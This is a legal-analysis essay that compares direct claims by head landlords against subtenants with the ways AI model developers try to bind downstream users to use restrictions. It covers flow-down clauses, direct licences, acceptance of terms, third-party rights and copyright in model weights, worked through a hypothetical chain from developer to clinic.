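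### Why the subtenant owes anything, and how much

The usual justification for these claims is that the subtenant uses the landlord's property. García García and Yamaguchi note that the state of a building depends in practice on whoever occupies it. For rent, they also report a concern about collusion. A tenant could sublet to a related company that then stops paying, while the tenant declares itself insolvent. Without a direct claim, the landlord would have an occupier who owed it nothing and a tenant who could not pay, although it might still be able to end the headlease.

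Conseil national des barreaux's *Votre avocat vous informe* reports a French case in which a residential tenant had sublet on Airbnb for short stays without permission. The Court of Cassation treated the income as "civil fruits" of the property, which belonged to the owner, and approved an order that the tenant hand it over. The ruling supports the idea behind direct claims but is not an example of one, because the owner's claim was against the tenant rather than the guests.

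The limits on direct claims protect the subtenant from liabilities it did not accept. The subtenant pays no more rent than the sublease requires, and García García and Yamaguchi argue that it should never have to pay the same rent twice. For duties that come from the headlease, the subtenant is protected because it could have found out about them, since an ordinary headlease predates the sublease.

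García García and Yamaguchi examine a case where this is impossible. The owner of a shopping centre sells it to an investor and immediately rents it back, keeping a supermarket there. The other shopkeepers, who had been the seller's tenants, become its subtenants without being asked, and usually never learn what the new headlease contains. García García and Yamaguchi doubt whether article 1551 should apply here. If it does, they argue, the shopkeepers should owe the investor only what their original leases required. The same reasoning would protect Carrow if Dunmore introduced a new restriction after Carrow had subscribed to Appleby's app.

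### The United States

In American law, as in English law, a subtenant ordinarily has neither privity of contract nor privity of estate with the head landlord. A landlord who wants rent from the occupier may therefore argue that the sublease was really an assignment. This argument succeeded in *Ernst v Conditt* (1964), where a tenant had passed on the site of a go-kart track for the whole remaining term in a document that used the word "sublet". The Tennessee Court of Appeals held that the transfer was an assignment and that the new occupier owed the landlord rent. In *Davis v Vidal* (1912), however, the tenant had kept a right to retake the premises if the new occupier defaulted. The Texas Supreme Court held that this made the transfer a sublease, so the landlord could not recover rent from the occupier.

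Under a true sublease, the landlord can still enforce a use restriction against the subtenant as an equitable servitude, the American counterpart of a restrictive covenant under *Tulk v Moxhay*. That could stop the wine counter, but to recover rent or damages, the landlord will usually need a promise from the subtenant.

A subtenant may make that promise directly to the landlord, as in England, typically by agreeing to "assume" the headlease. The subtenant may instead promise the tenant, in the sublease, to perform the tenant's duties under the headlease. The landlord can then sue as a third-party beneficiary if the promise was meant to benefit the landlord. American courts allowed such claims well before the English reform of 1999. In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay it to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same amount. New York's highest court let Lawrence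 sue Fox on that promise.

A sublease that is only "subject to" the headlease does not ordinarily contain a promise by the subtenant to perform the headlease obligations. The phrase gives the subtenant notice that its rights depend on the headlease. A landlord who wants to be able to sue the subtenant for repairs should insist on the word "assume" or something equally clear.

American reformers have also questioned the touch and concern test. In *Neponsit Property Owners' Association v Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank* (1938), the buyer of a building plot had promised to pay an annual charge for the upkeep of roads, a beach and other shared facilities. A bank later acquired the plot and refused to pay. Courts had often doubted that a promise to pay money touched and concerned the land, but New York's highest court enforced this one because in substance it affected the owners' rights to enjoy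 the shared facilities.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed dropping the touch and concern test in its *Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes* (2000). Under the *Restatement*, a covenant is valid unless it is illegal, unconstitutional or contrary to public policy, for example because it is unconscionable or unreasonably restrains trade. The argument for this change is that the old test is vague and lets judges strike down promises they dislike without explaining what is wrong with them. Under the new rule, the judge in *Congleton* would have had to ask whether the ban on outside workers was an unreasonable restraint, not whether it affected the land.

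This reform would give a head landlord only limited help. A restatement has legal force only where courts adopt it, and many American courts still apply the touch and concern requirement. This one also excludes lease covenants to the extent that special rules of landlord and tenant law apply to them. For the covenants it does cover, it does not pass every duty to someone who rents the burdened land. A duty to act passes only if a person in possession can more reasonably perform it than the owner can, so a duty to install an expensive new roof would often not pass.

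### Do these claims extend to licensed rights?

A direct claim would appeal to Dunmore because it would not need a contract with Carrow. Most of the codes, however, refer to leased things, and some define a thing narrowly. Article 85 of the Japanese code limits "things" to tangible ones, which rules out a straightforward use of article 613 for a software licence. Section 90 of the German code has the same limit. German law does recognise a usufructuary lease, which lets the holder use the property and take its produce or income. LawEuro's *Subtitle 4. Usufructuary lease* translates section 584 as referring to such a lease "of a plot of land or of a right". But a duty to return something at the end of the lease would not control how a sublicensee used a model in the meantime.

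The French wording leaves a little more room. Criminocorpus lists article 1753 among the special rules for *baux à loyer*. The Belgian version of the Napoleonic code in Wallex's *Du contrat de louage* defines these as lettings of houses and movables, and French law counts many intangible rights as movables. But the same code defines a letting as a grant of use for a certain time and price, and Dunmore publishes its weights free of charge. Article 1753 would in any case let Dunmore claim only rent.

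García García and Yamaguchi write that a lease of a business in Spain covers a set of tangible and intangible assets and rights and is governed by the civil code. If a tenant sublet a whole business, the landlord might argue that article 1551 also covered the software licences that came with it. Extending that argument to a licence granted on its own would be a considerable step.

Swiss law offers the best textual argument. Under article 275, as translated in swissrights.ch's *OR Art. 275*, a usufructuary lease can grant the use of "a productive object or right". Article 291(3), in Omnilex's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, gives the head lessor the same direct power over how a sublessee uses what is leased as an ordinary landlord has over a subtenant. If a model licence counted as a usufructuary lease of a right, Dunmore might be able to hold a sublicensee to the permitted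 uses.

This argument is open to serious objections. Article 291 concerns use of "the object", but article 275 distinguishes an object from a right, so the direct power may not cover rights. A usufructuary lease also requires rent. Finally, Carrow has only a subscription to an app, which may not include a sublicence of the model.

In *M2Trade* (2012), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on a chain of software licences. The developer said it had licensed its programs to one company in a corporate group, which licensed them to a second, which licensed them to a third. After the first company stopped paying, the developer ended that company's licence and claimed €45,900 from the third company's insolvency administrator for using the programs without permission. The court rejected the claim because the third company's sublicence had survived.

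However, the court held that once a head licence ends, the licensor can require its former licensee to transfer any claim to unpaid sublicence fees. It based this on unjust enrichment, the law on recovering gains that someone has no legal right to keep. The court compared software supplied for recurring fees to a lease, but it did not give the licensor a direct claim like those in the French and Spanish codes. The licensor's right was against its own licensee and concerned only fees, so it would not help Dunmore enforce a ban on unsupervised diagnosis.

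The route could also be hard to use in a longer chain. Another German court had already refused to make the second company transfer to the first its fee claims against the third. The BGH left open whether this would obstruct the developer, and held that a sublicence's survival could not depend on such difficulties.

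## Passing restrictions down by contract: flow-down clauses, direct licences and third-party rights

A head landlord can often refuse consent to a sublease until the subtenant signs a promise. Dunmore cannot do this, because Appleby can download Finch's weights without asking Dunmore. Developers that publish weights therefore try to obtain the same promise through their licences. They may use a flow-down clause, which obliges each licensee to impose the restrictions on the people it supplies, or a direct licence from the developer to each recipient, which the companies in between only pass on. Many licences contain elements of both.

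### Flow-down clauses

The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, have some of the most explicit flow-down clauses. One, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, was released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. An attachment lists the banned uses, which include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. Anyone who distributes the model must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs its use, tell later users about them, and give recipients a copy of the licence. Distribution includes running the model as an online service, so Appleby could not avoid the clause by keeping the weights on its own servers.

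Other developers borrowed this wording. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a nearly identical clause in the model agreement for V3 in December 2024, and its list of bans also covered military use. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that bans no uses. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models also required an "enforceable provision" in every later agreement, but put the bans in a separate policy on a web page. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, which has no flow-down clause for use restrictions.

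The RAIL wording does not specify who must be able to enforce the provision. Suppose Dunmore uses such a clause, Finch imposes the ban on Appleby as required, and Appleby writes it into the app's terms. Carrow accepts those terms and then lets the app diagnose patients without supervision. Appleby can sue Carrow for breaking its promise to Appleby. Dunmore can sue Finch only if Finch broke a promise to Dunmore, and Finch kept its promise by imposing the ban.

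Dunmore might answer that Finch promised more. Open RAIL-M also obliges a licensee to "require all of Your users" to comply. If "require" means "ensure", Carrow's conduct puts Appleby in breach towards Finch and Finch in breach towards Dunmore, and each company can try to recover its loss from the next one down. If it means "impose a duty", Dunmore can sue nobody, even though the chain of promises is complete. The second reading seems more natural, since Finch has no control over a clinic two steps away.

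Appleby has little reason to sue a paying customer. In *Amsprop* the head landlord had made its tenant, Keddie, promise to enforce one of the restrictions against the subtenant, but Open RAIL-M contains no express duty to sue a user who breaks a ban or to cut that user off.

Some companies pass terms on much more loosely. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, a page for customers of its data platform, lists models with links to their licences and use policies. It describes the links as "provided for your convenience" and makes customers responsible for compliance. That probably helps Databricks if a customer misuses a model. On its own, though, it gives the model's developer a weak basis for a claim, because the customer has not clearly promised anyone to avoid a particular use.

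### Direct licences

The standard example of a direct licence comes from free software. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, each recipient of a copy "automatically receives a license from the original licensor". Because the original licensor grants the permission, a company that passes on the software cannot broaden that permission.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has no sentence quite like that, but its structure suggests the same arrangement. The permission is "non-transferable", and the licensee's listed rights do not include granting sublicences. A licensee that redistributes the model must instead supply a copy of the agreement. People agree to the terms by clicking to accept them or by "using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials". Meta used the same words in its licence for Llama 3.2.

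An exception in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* supports this reading. Section 2 required very large companies to request a separate licence from Meta, but it did not apply to anyone who received the model "from a Licensee as part of an integrated end user product". Those recipients would not need this exemption unless the rest of the agreement applied to them.

It is less clear that these terms would reach a clinic like Carrow. Suppose Dunmore used Meta's wording. The Llama 4 redistribution clause covers a "product or service" that contains the model, so it covers Appleby's app. But Appleby must supply a copy of the agreement "with any such Llama Materials", and a subscriber to an app receives none. Appleby could reasonably argue that it need only display "Built with Llama", which the clause also requires. Carrow would then learn which model it was using without seeing the terms.

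Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a separate document that the licence incorporates, lists the banned uses. It expressly applies to anyone who accesses or uses the model, which would include Carrow. The policy also forbids licensees to "allow others to use" the model for the banned purposes. If Appleby knew what Carrow was doing and let it continue, the developer would have a claim against Appleby under this wording without having to show that Carrow had agreed to anything.

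Direct licences and flow-down clauses differ most when somebody leaves the terms out, which is a realistic problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed the safety template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* on the assumption that documents go missing or become outdated as people copy and modify a model.

| Event | With a flow-down clause | With a direct licence |
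|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes the terms on, and Carrow breaks the ban | Appleby can sue Carrow. Dunmore needs a third-party right. | Dunmore can sue Carrow if Carrow accepted Dunmore's terms. |
| Finch leaves the terms out | Dunmore can sue Finch. Appleby has promised nothing. | Appleby's permission still excludes the banned use, but Appleby has promised nothing. |
| Appleby leaves the terms out | Finch can sue Appleby. Carrow has promised nothing. | Dunmore can sue Appleby if the terms required Appleby to pass them on. Carrow has promised nothing. |

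Finch's omission matters less under a direct licence because Appleby's permission comes from Dunmore. If Finch deletes the licence file and labels its version "free for any use", Appleby still has only the permission that Dunmore offered. But Appleby has not agreed to a contract it never saw, so Dunmore would have to sue for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract, and would need a copyright in the weights.

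The doubt about copyright also affects the contract. Under English law, someone who gave nothing in return for a promise cannot enforce it unless it is in a deed, which is why the groom lost in *Tweddle v Atkinson*. Dunmore gave Finch a file, but Appleby got its file from Finch, so Dunmore gave Appleby only permission to use it. If Dunmore had no right to stop Appleby using the weights, that permission may be worth nothing, and Appleby can argue that it received nothing in return for its promise.

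A careful company in Appleby's position would look past Finch to the earlier licences in the chain. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises businesses to check the licensing history of any weights that were modified or obtained through an intermediary.

### What counts as acceptance

Both designs depend on somebody agreeing to terms, but people often download models with a single command. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lets a developer require visitors to log in and accept the terms before they can download the files. Meta has done this for Llama models.

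Someone who clicks to accept terms will find it hard to avoid them later. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a lottery player claimed a £1 million prize from an online game, but the operator said the prize was £10. The Court of Appeal held that the operator's terms formed part of the contract because the player had clicked to accept them and could have read them through links. The operator did not have to make the player scroll through the whole text.

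But Dunmore's gate covers only downloads from Dunmore's own page. If Finch publishes its version without one, Appleby may receive the weights and a licence file in the same download. English law requires reasonable notice of the terms before or at the time of the contract, though Appleby need not have read them. In *Olley v Marlborough Court* (1949), a hotel could not rely on a notice in a guest's bedroom, because the guests had made their contract at the reception desk. Appleby could raise the same objection to a licence file that nobody could open until the download had finished.

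Dunmore can fairly reply that Appleby did not pay for the download and did not have to use what it received, so there may have been no contract until it used the model. By then it had the file. A business that regularly takes models from repositories also knows that they come with licences, and a court might well find that it accepted the terms by using the model.

Chae and colleagues observe that American courts are generally sceptical of "browsewrap", terms that a website links to without asking anyone to agree. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a button, and the licence terms appeared only if they scrolled further down the page. The court held that they had not agreed to those terms. (Chae and colleagues describe *Specht* in a footnote as a ruling against "clickwrap", where the user clicks to agree, but the users in that case had not done so.)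 In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), the court held that even a link close to the buttons a customer had to press did not bind the customer without some further notice or sign of agreement.

A company that knows the terms can be bound by them even if it never clicked to accept. In *Register.com v Verio* (2004), a company took data from a website every day and saw the site's terms each time. The court held that it could not keep taking the data while rejecting the terms. Appleby's engineers might be in that position if they had read Dunmore's licence on an earlier project. Carrow would not be, since nobody there has heard of Dunmore.

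Many developers give no notice of acceptable-use terms in the model's documentation, the most obvious place for it. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues could identify an acceptable-use policy from the documentation of only 106 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face.

English law also requires more notice for a term that is onerous or unusual. In the leading case, *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1988), an advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them two weeks late. The delivery note imposed a charge of £5 a day for each one, and the library billed the agency nearly £3,800. The Court of Appeal held that the library had not done enough to draw attention to such an extreme charge, and allowed it only a reasonable sum.

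A court would have no difficulty on this ground with a ban on fraud or malware, but a ban on unsupervised diagnosis is harder to classify. Such bans are fairly common in the industry, which counts against calling this one unusual, but it could put a medical app company out of business. Dunmore would be safer putting it on the download page than in the twelfth paragraph of an attachment. A clause that made users pay Dunmore a fixed sum for each breach would need to be much more prominent.

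### Policies that change at a web address

Open RAIL-M and the DeepSeek agreement list the banned uses in the licence itself, so anyone with a copy can see them. Google's older Gemma terms and the Llama licences refer instead to a policy on a website. The Llama 4 policy gives a web address for its "most recent copy".

This leaves some doubt about what a licensee has agreed to. Suppose Dunmore's policy allowed supervised diagnosis when Finch downloaded the model in March, and Dunmore banned all medical uses in September. Under English law, one party cannot normally change a contract alone unless the contract clearly gives that party the power to do so. A sentence about where to find the newest version does not obviously give Dunmore that power. Dunmore would have a stronger case if the licence applied the policy "as amended from time to time", though a court might still read those words narrowly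 if Dunmore relied on them to make a drastic change.

The American case *Douglas v US District Court* (2007) supports the licensee. A telephone company put revised terms on its website without telling an existing customer. The court of appeals held that the new terms did not bind the customer, because parties to a contract need not keep checking a website to see whether the other side has changed the terms.

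A change to the list is even less likely to bind parties further down a chain of flow-down clauses. Finch copied the March list into its agreement with Appleby, and Appleby copied it into its agreement with Carrow. Unless those agreements also provide for updates, Carrow has still promised to follow only the March list. People who download the model on different dates may also have agreed to different versions, so Dunmore would need to keep every version and prove which one was online on the relevant day.

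### A policy beside a permissive licence

Some developers publish a use policy but release the model under a standard open-source licence. In his 2024 survey, Klyman counted a separate document as an acceptable-use policy only if the developer's licence or terms of service made it binding by referring to it. Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models would probably not meet that standard. Chae and colleagues found that most of the popular Qwen models used Apache 2.0, and that neither their licences nor their model cards (the documents that describe a model to users) mentioned the policy.

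According to Chae and colleagues, Apache 2.0 "leaves no doctrinal room" for a separate policy that bans certain uses. Section 2 of the licence gives everyone a broad permission to copy, adapt and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for redistributing it, such as including the licence and keeping the copyright notices. They argue that this list is complete, so a developer cannot add a use ban by publishing another document. They also point out that the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not accept licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, so an approved licence cannot exclude medicine.

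Their argument is strong about the permission itself. If Appleby receives a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, the licence allows it to use the model for diagnosis. The conflict is even clearer with the MIT licence, which lets people deal in the software "without restriction".

Their argument goes too far if it means that no separate promise could bind a user. Apache 2.0 does not stop a user from promising the developer something in another contract, just as a person with permission to cross a field can promise the farmer not to cross it at night. The developer would have to prove that the user made the promise and explain why it gave the user a wider permission at the same time. If the model card does not mention the policy, the developer would probably be unable to prove the promise. Chae and colleagues also cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 to show that nobody needs to accept the licence, but that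 section is about offering warranties to later recipients. They may have meant section 9 of version 3 of the GPL, under which nobody has to accept the licence just to receive or run a copy.

The content of the policy matters too. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, it asked users in the accompanying usage policy only to comply with applicable law. That creates little conflict, because users have to obey the law anyway. The Qwen policy covers high-risk uses and the protection of minors, and Chae and colleagues list warnings and removal among its sanctions. Those sanctions suit an online service, but Alibaba cannot remove a model from Appleby's own server.

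A permissive licence can also allow restrictions further down the chain. Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work put "additional or different" terms on their modified version. If Dunmore had used Apache 2.0, Finch could still have banned unsupervised diagnosis in the licence for its fine-tuned weights. Enforcing the ban would then fall to Finch, and Appleby could avoid it by using Dunmore's original weights instead.

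Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, attaching the use policy to the licence as an exhibit and extending the permission to rights other than copyright. This would remove the contradiction between the licence and the policy. However, the Open Source Initiative could not approve the new licence under its present rules, and the change would not solve the problem of users who never see the terms.

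### Letting the developer enforce the last contract

If Appleby has made Carrow promise to supervise diagnoses, Dunmore may be able to enforce that promise under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. The Act would apply if English law governed the contract between Appleby and Carrow, whatever law governed Dunmore's own licence.

The safest method is an express term in Appleby's contract. Section 1 requires the contract to identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description. Appleby could therefore write that "the developer of any model used in this app may enforce clause 7", even if it expected to change models later. Dunmore could then seek any remedy it would have had as a party to the contract.

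Without such a term, Dunmore would have to show that clause 7 purports to confer a benefit on it. In *Dolphin Maritime v Sveriges* (2009), the High Court held that a contract does not do this merely because performance would improve the outsider's position. Benefiting the outsider must be one of the purposes of the bargain. Carrow could argue that the ban protects patients, or that Appleby included it only to avoid breaking its own licence. Neuberger J accepted a similar argument in *Amsprop*, finding that the repair clauses in the underlease protected the tenant in the middle.

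Many English contracts also contain a standard sentence excluding third-party rights under the 1999 Act. If Appleby's lawyers leave that sentence in, Dunmore cannot enforce the ban, even though Appleby has complied with a flow-down clause like the one in Open RAIL-M. A developer that wants to sue end users should therefore require each licensee to give it an express right to enforce, rather than asking only for an "enforceable provision".

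Even an express right is weaker than a promise made directly to Dunmore. Appleby and Carrow might agree to delete the ban, although section 2 of the Act requires Dunmore's consent if Dunmore has told Carrow that it assents to the term, or if it has relied on the term and Carrow knew this or should have foreseen it. Dunmore is unlikely to have told Carrow that it assents, because it does not know that Carrow exists. The contract can also allow changes without Dunmore's consent. Under section 3, Carrow can use defences against Dunmore that it would have had against Appleby. For example, if an Appleby salesperson had falsely told Carrow that the developer allowed unsupervised diagnosis, Carrow might be able to set the contract aside, and Dunmore's claim would then fail.

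The Act also does not add terms to a contract. If Appleby left the ban out of its terms, Dunmore would have no term to enforce against Carrow, however carefully it had drafted its licence with Finch. A promise by Carrow does not bind a doctor who works there, although Carrow would be in breach if it let the doctor break the ban.

### *Software Freedom Conservancy v Vizio*

American courts have been considering a third-party claim on a software licence since 2021. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a non-profit that promotes free software, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software on it under version 2 of the GPL. The licence requires companies that distribute such software to make available its source code, the human-readable form of the program. SFC thought Vizio's responses to its requests were inadequate and sued in California. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers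 Enforce Open Source* (2026), SFC is suing as a consumer who bought a television, not as an author of the software.

SFC's main argument is that Vizio promised the software's authors to provide the code, and that buyers of its televisions are the intended beneficiaries of that promise. Vizio replied that this was really a copyright claim. The US Copyright Act displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims, and SFC owned no copyright to sue on. According to SFC's own case history, a federal court rejected this argument and Vizio then tried it again in state court. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court also rejected it in December 2023 and refused to end the case without a trial.

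It is harder to say whether the GPL gives buyers a right to sue. In *Goonewardene v ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that an outsider must show that it would benefit from the contract, that a motivating purpose of the parties was to give it that benefit, and that letting it sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Past statements about the licence can therefore become evidence. Vizio pointed to guidance suggesting that only copyright holders could enforce the GPL, some of it from SFC itself and some from the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence. *We Were Wrong About the GPLs* (Mitchell, 2023) recounts that SFC's lawyers told the court all of this guidance was legally wrong.

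SFC also claims that Vizio promised it the source code directly. A menu on the television allegedly offered the code on request, and an SFC employee allegedly accepted the offer through customer support. On 4 December 2025 the judge tentatively ruled that Vizio had a duty to provide the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). But Baker Botts reports that the judge sent both claims to a jury in February 2026. The parties disagreed about who had asked for the code and when, and they also disputed the evidence about the GPL's intent and scope. PPC Land gave the trial date as 10 August 2026.

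On 23 December 2025, the court ruled for Vizio on a separate point, holding that the licence does not require a manufacturer to let people reinstall modified software on a device or to keep the device working after they do. SFC responded that it had never claimed that devices must keep working. The court based its ruling on the wording of the licence. This suggests that a developer cannot count on a court to add restrictions just because they would serve the licence's general purpose.

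A win for SFC on the third-party claim would help Dunmore only indirectly, because the two are at opposite ends of their chains. SFC, at the bottom, is suing the company in the middle on a promise made to the people at the top, whereas Dunmore, at the top, would be suing Carrow, the clinic at the bottom, on a promise made to Appleby. In California, Dunmore would have to show that protecting it was a motivating purpose of the contract between Appleby and Carrow, which would be difficult if the contract did not mention developers and Carrow had never heard of Dunmore.

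SFC's direct claim suggests a simpler approach, because it does not depend on what rights anyone intended a third party to have. Dunmore could require Appleby to show every new customer a short agreement with Dunmore, and to allow access to the app only after the customer clicks to accept it. Carrow would then have made its promise to Dunmore, much as a subtenant does in a direct covenant with the head landlord. Dunmore would still rely on Appleby to show the agreement, and would have to give Carrow something in return for its promise.

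## Copyright in model weights as the basis for binding strangers

A contract can bind a remote user only if the user promised something, and Appleby may have downloaded Finch's weights without promising anything. Copyright is a property right under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, and the owner can enforce it against anyone who copies the work without permission, even someone who promised nothing. The owner also does not need a link like privity of estate, which lets Lund sue Ames, who signed nothing, only because Ames took over the lease.

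Dunmore would therefore be in a much stronger position if it owned copyright in its weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably own no such copyright, and that some American courts may then stop them from using contracts to recreate the protection it would give.

### From running a model to infringing copyright

Running a model involves copying it. Appleby downloads the file to a disk, and its server loads the weights into memory. The 1988 Act treats electronic storage as copying, even if the copy lasts only briefly. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about devices that let games consoles play pirated games, the High Court held that a console's memory chip was an infringing copy for the short time it held part of a game. American courts have taken a similar view of computer memory since *MAI v Peak* (1993), where a repair company infringed copyright by switching on customers'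 computers, which loaded the operating system into memory.

Each copy needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The 1988 Act has an exception for some temporary copies, but it does not cover computer programs or copies with independent economic significance. It also would not excuse the permanent file on Appleby's disk.

Good faith would not protect Appleby either. Under the Act, an infringer escapes damages if it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that copyright existed in the work, but a mistaken belief that Finch could grant a wider permission is no defence. Dunmore would not have to show that Appleby knew about the ban on unsupervised diagnosis, whereas Lund has to show under *Tulk v Moxhay* that Shaw had notice of the alcohol ban.

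Finch cannot enlarge the permission by sublicensing. If Dunmore allows Finch to copy the weights, and to let others copy them, only for supervised diagnosis, Finch has no wider permission to give Appleby. Lord Templeman explained restrictive covenants in the same way in *Rhone v Stephens*. A direct licence from Dunmore has the same limits from the start. (What happens to Appleby if Finch later loses its own licence is a separate question, as is the effect of selling a copy outright.)

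Copyright also gives a developer some power over positive acts, which *Tulk* does not give a landlord. Dunmore cannot use copyright to order Appleby to credit it, but can make credit a condition of permission to distribute the weights. Appleby can avoid the duty by giving up the permission, as in *Halsall v Brizell*.

Dunmore can enforce copyright in the weights only against people who copy them, and Carrow doesn't copy them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court found that users of a hosted image generator never received a copy of the model. Carrow uses Appleby's app in the same way. Dunmore's copyright claim would therefore be against Appleby, and it would affect Carrow mainly by forcing Appleby to change or withdraw the app.

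### Conditions and covenants

American courts distinguish a condition in a copyright licence, which limits the permission itself, from a covenant, which here means a separate promise. Copying a work in breach of a condition may infringe copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract, because the permission to copy remains. If Dunmore's ban is a covenant, it binds Appleby only if Appleby has made a contract with Dunmore.

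*Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008) concerned software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that published the software for free under the open-source Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description of the changes, all of which the licence required. The trial court thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract.

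The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence called its terms conditions and allowed people to copy and modify the files "provided that" they met those terms, and California courts usually read "provided that" as creating a condition. The court also accepted that someone who gives software away can have an economic interest in being credited, because credit can attract users and contributors to a project. Chae and colleagues cite the case when they describe open-source licences as one-sided grants of permission that nobody has to accept.

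Under *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), the wording of a licence is not enough to make a breach copyright infringement. Blizzard's terms for its online game *World of Warcraft* banned bots, programs that play on a person's behalf, and MDY sold a bot called Glider. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider went outside their licence and so infringed copyright whenever their computers loaded the game into memory. It also argued that MDY was liable for its part in that infringement.

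The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the ban on bots was a covenant. For a breach to infringe copyright, the court required a "nexus", or connection, between the term and one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Glider neither altered nor copied the game. The court explained that a player who broke the contract's ban on making adapted versions would infringe copyright, but one who broke its ban on disrupting other people's games, for example by harassing them with messages, would not.

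The judges were concerned that a software company could otherwise turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence conditional on users avoiding it. Many AI developers attempt something close to this in their acceptable-use policies, most of which prohibit harassment.

Attribution is the easiest of the common terms in model licences to enforce as a condition. If Dunmore lets people distribute its weights provided that they name Dunmore, and Finch distributes them without doing so, Finch's position resembles Katzer's. If Dunmore instead requires Appleby to display a notice on Appleby's website, the requirement is less closely connected with copying, because the website does not contain the weights.

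A ban on training rival models may or may not have the necessary nexus with copyright, depending on how the rival is built. If a company modifies Dunmore's weights, it copies and adapts them, so the ban has that nexus. If it trains a rival on the model's answers, it only runs the model in the ordinary way and collects the answers, in which Dunmore probably has no copyright.

Even if such a ban meets the nexus test, a defendant may raise copyright misuse, a defence that applies when an owner uses a copyright to control something the copyright does not cover. In *Lasercomb v Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The court refused to enforce the copyright, even though the defendants had never agreed to that licence. The defence could therefore help a stranger in a dispute unrelated to the ban. If Dunmore sued Appleby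 over medical diagnosis, Appleby might point to a ban on rivals elsewhere in the same licence.

Dunmore's ban on unsupervised diagnosis looks much like Blizzard's ban on bots. Dunmore could draft it as a limit on copying by allowing people to load the model into memory only to assist a clinician. Courts enforce some limits on purpose, such as non-commercial use only, and the attention to wording in *Jacobsen* would help Dunmore. But Blizzard also relied on copying into memory, and lost. Dunmore objects to diagnoses that no clinician checks, and Appleby's server makes the same copy of the weights whether or not a clinician checks the diagnosis.

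English courts have not developed a similar nexus test. They would ask which acts the licence permits, and an owner can limit permission by purpose. A clearly drafted ban on diagnosis might therefore work better as a condition in England than in California, if English law protects the weights at all.

### Human authorship and function in American law

American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office looks for a person who exercised creative control over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compares a person who types a prompt into an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley argue that the people who train a model are in the same position or a weaker one. Those people choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's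 billions of weights.

The courts upheld the human-author rule in *Thaler v Perlmutter*, in which Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his machine as its author. He lost in 2023 and on appeal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). But because Thaler did not name a human author, the case does not settle how much a human has to contribute, which is what a developer would want to argue about. The Copyright Office would probably consider that argument first, because the owner of an American work must normally apply to register it before suing.

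Henderson and Lemley also regard weights as functional. The US Copyright Act does not protect a procedure, process or method of operation, whatever form it takes, and weights are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output.

One reply compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. American courts have protected object code since *Apple v Franklin* (1983), although people cannot readily read it and it exists to make a machine work. Appleby would copy Dunmore's file in full, just as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas no programmer wrote an earlier, readable version of the weights.

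A developer could also compare itself to a photographer. In *Burrow-Giles v Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court protected a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had produced the image, because the photographer, Sarony, had arranged the pose, costume and light. Developers likewise choose their data carefully, write sample answers and train the model to respond in a particular manner. This is probably the best argument for human authorship, but developers can't foresee a model's weights the way Sarony could roughly foresee his picture. Many of the developers' choices are also meant to make the model work better, which makes them look functional.

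Another argument is that the weights are a compilation of the training data. A compilation can have its own copyright if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, even if other people own the contents. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering most of the public web is creative enough. Even if it were, the weights would have to be substantially similar to the dataset, and they rarely are. A developer could instead train a model to memorise text the developer wrote, then claim copyright in the stored text. Henderson and Lemley think this unlikely, partly because a developer would not want to support the argument, made by authors suing AI companies, that models contain copies of their books.

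Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model than the weights, because programmers write the software. But Appleby can usually run the same weights with other software, so a copyright in Dunmore's code would give Dunmore little control over the model.

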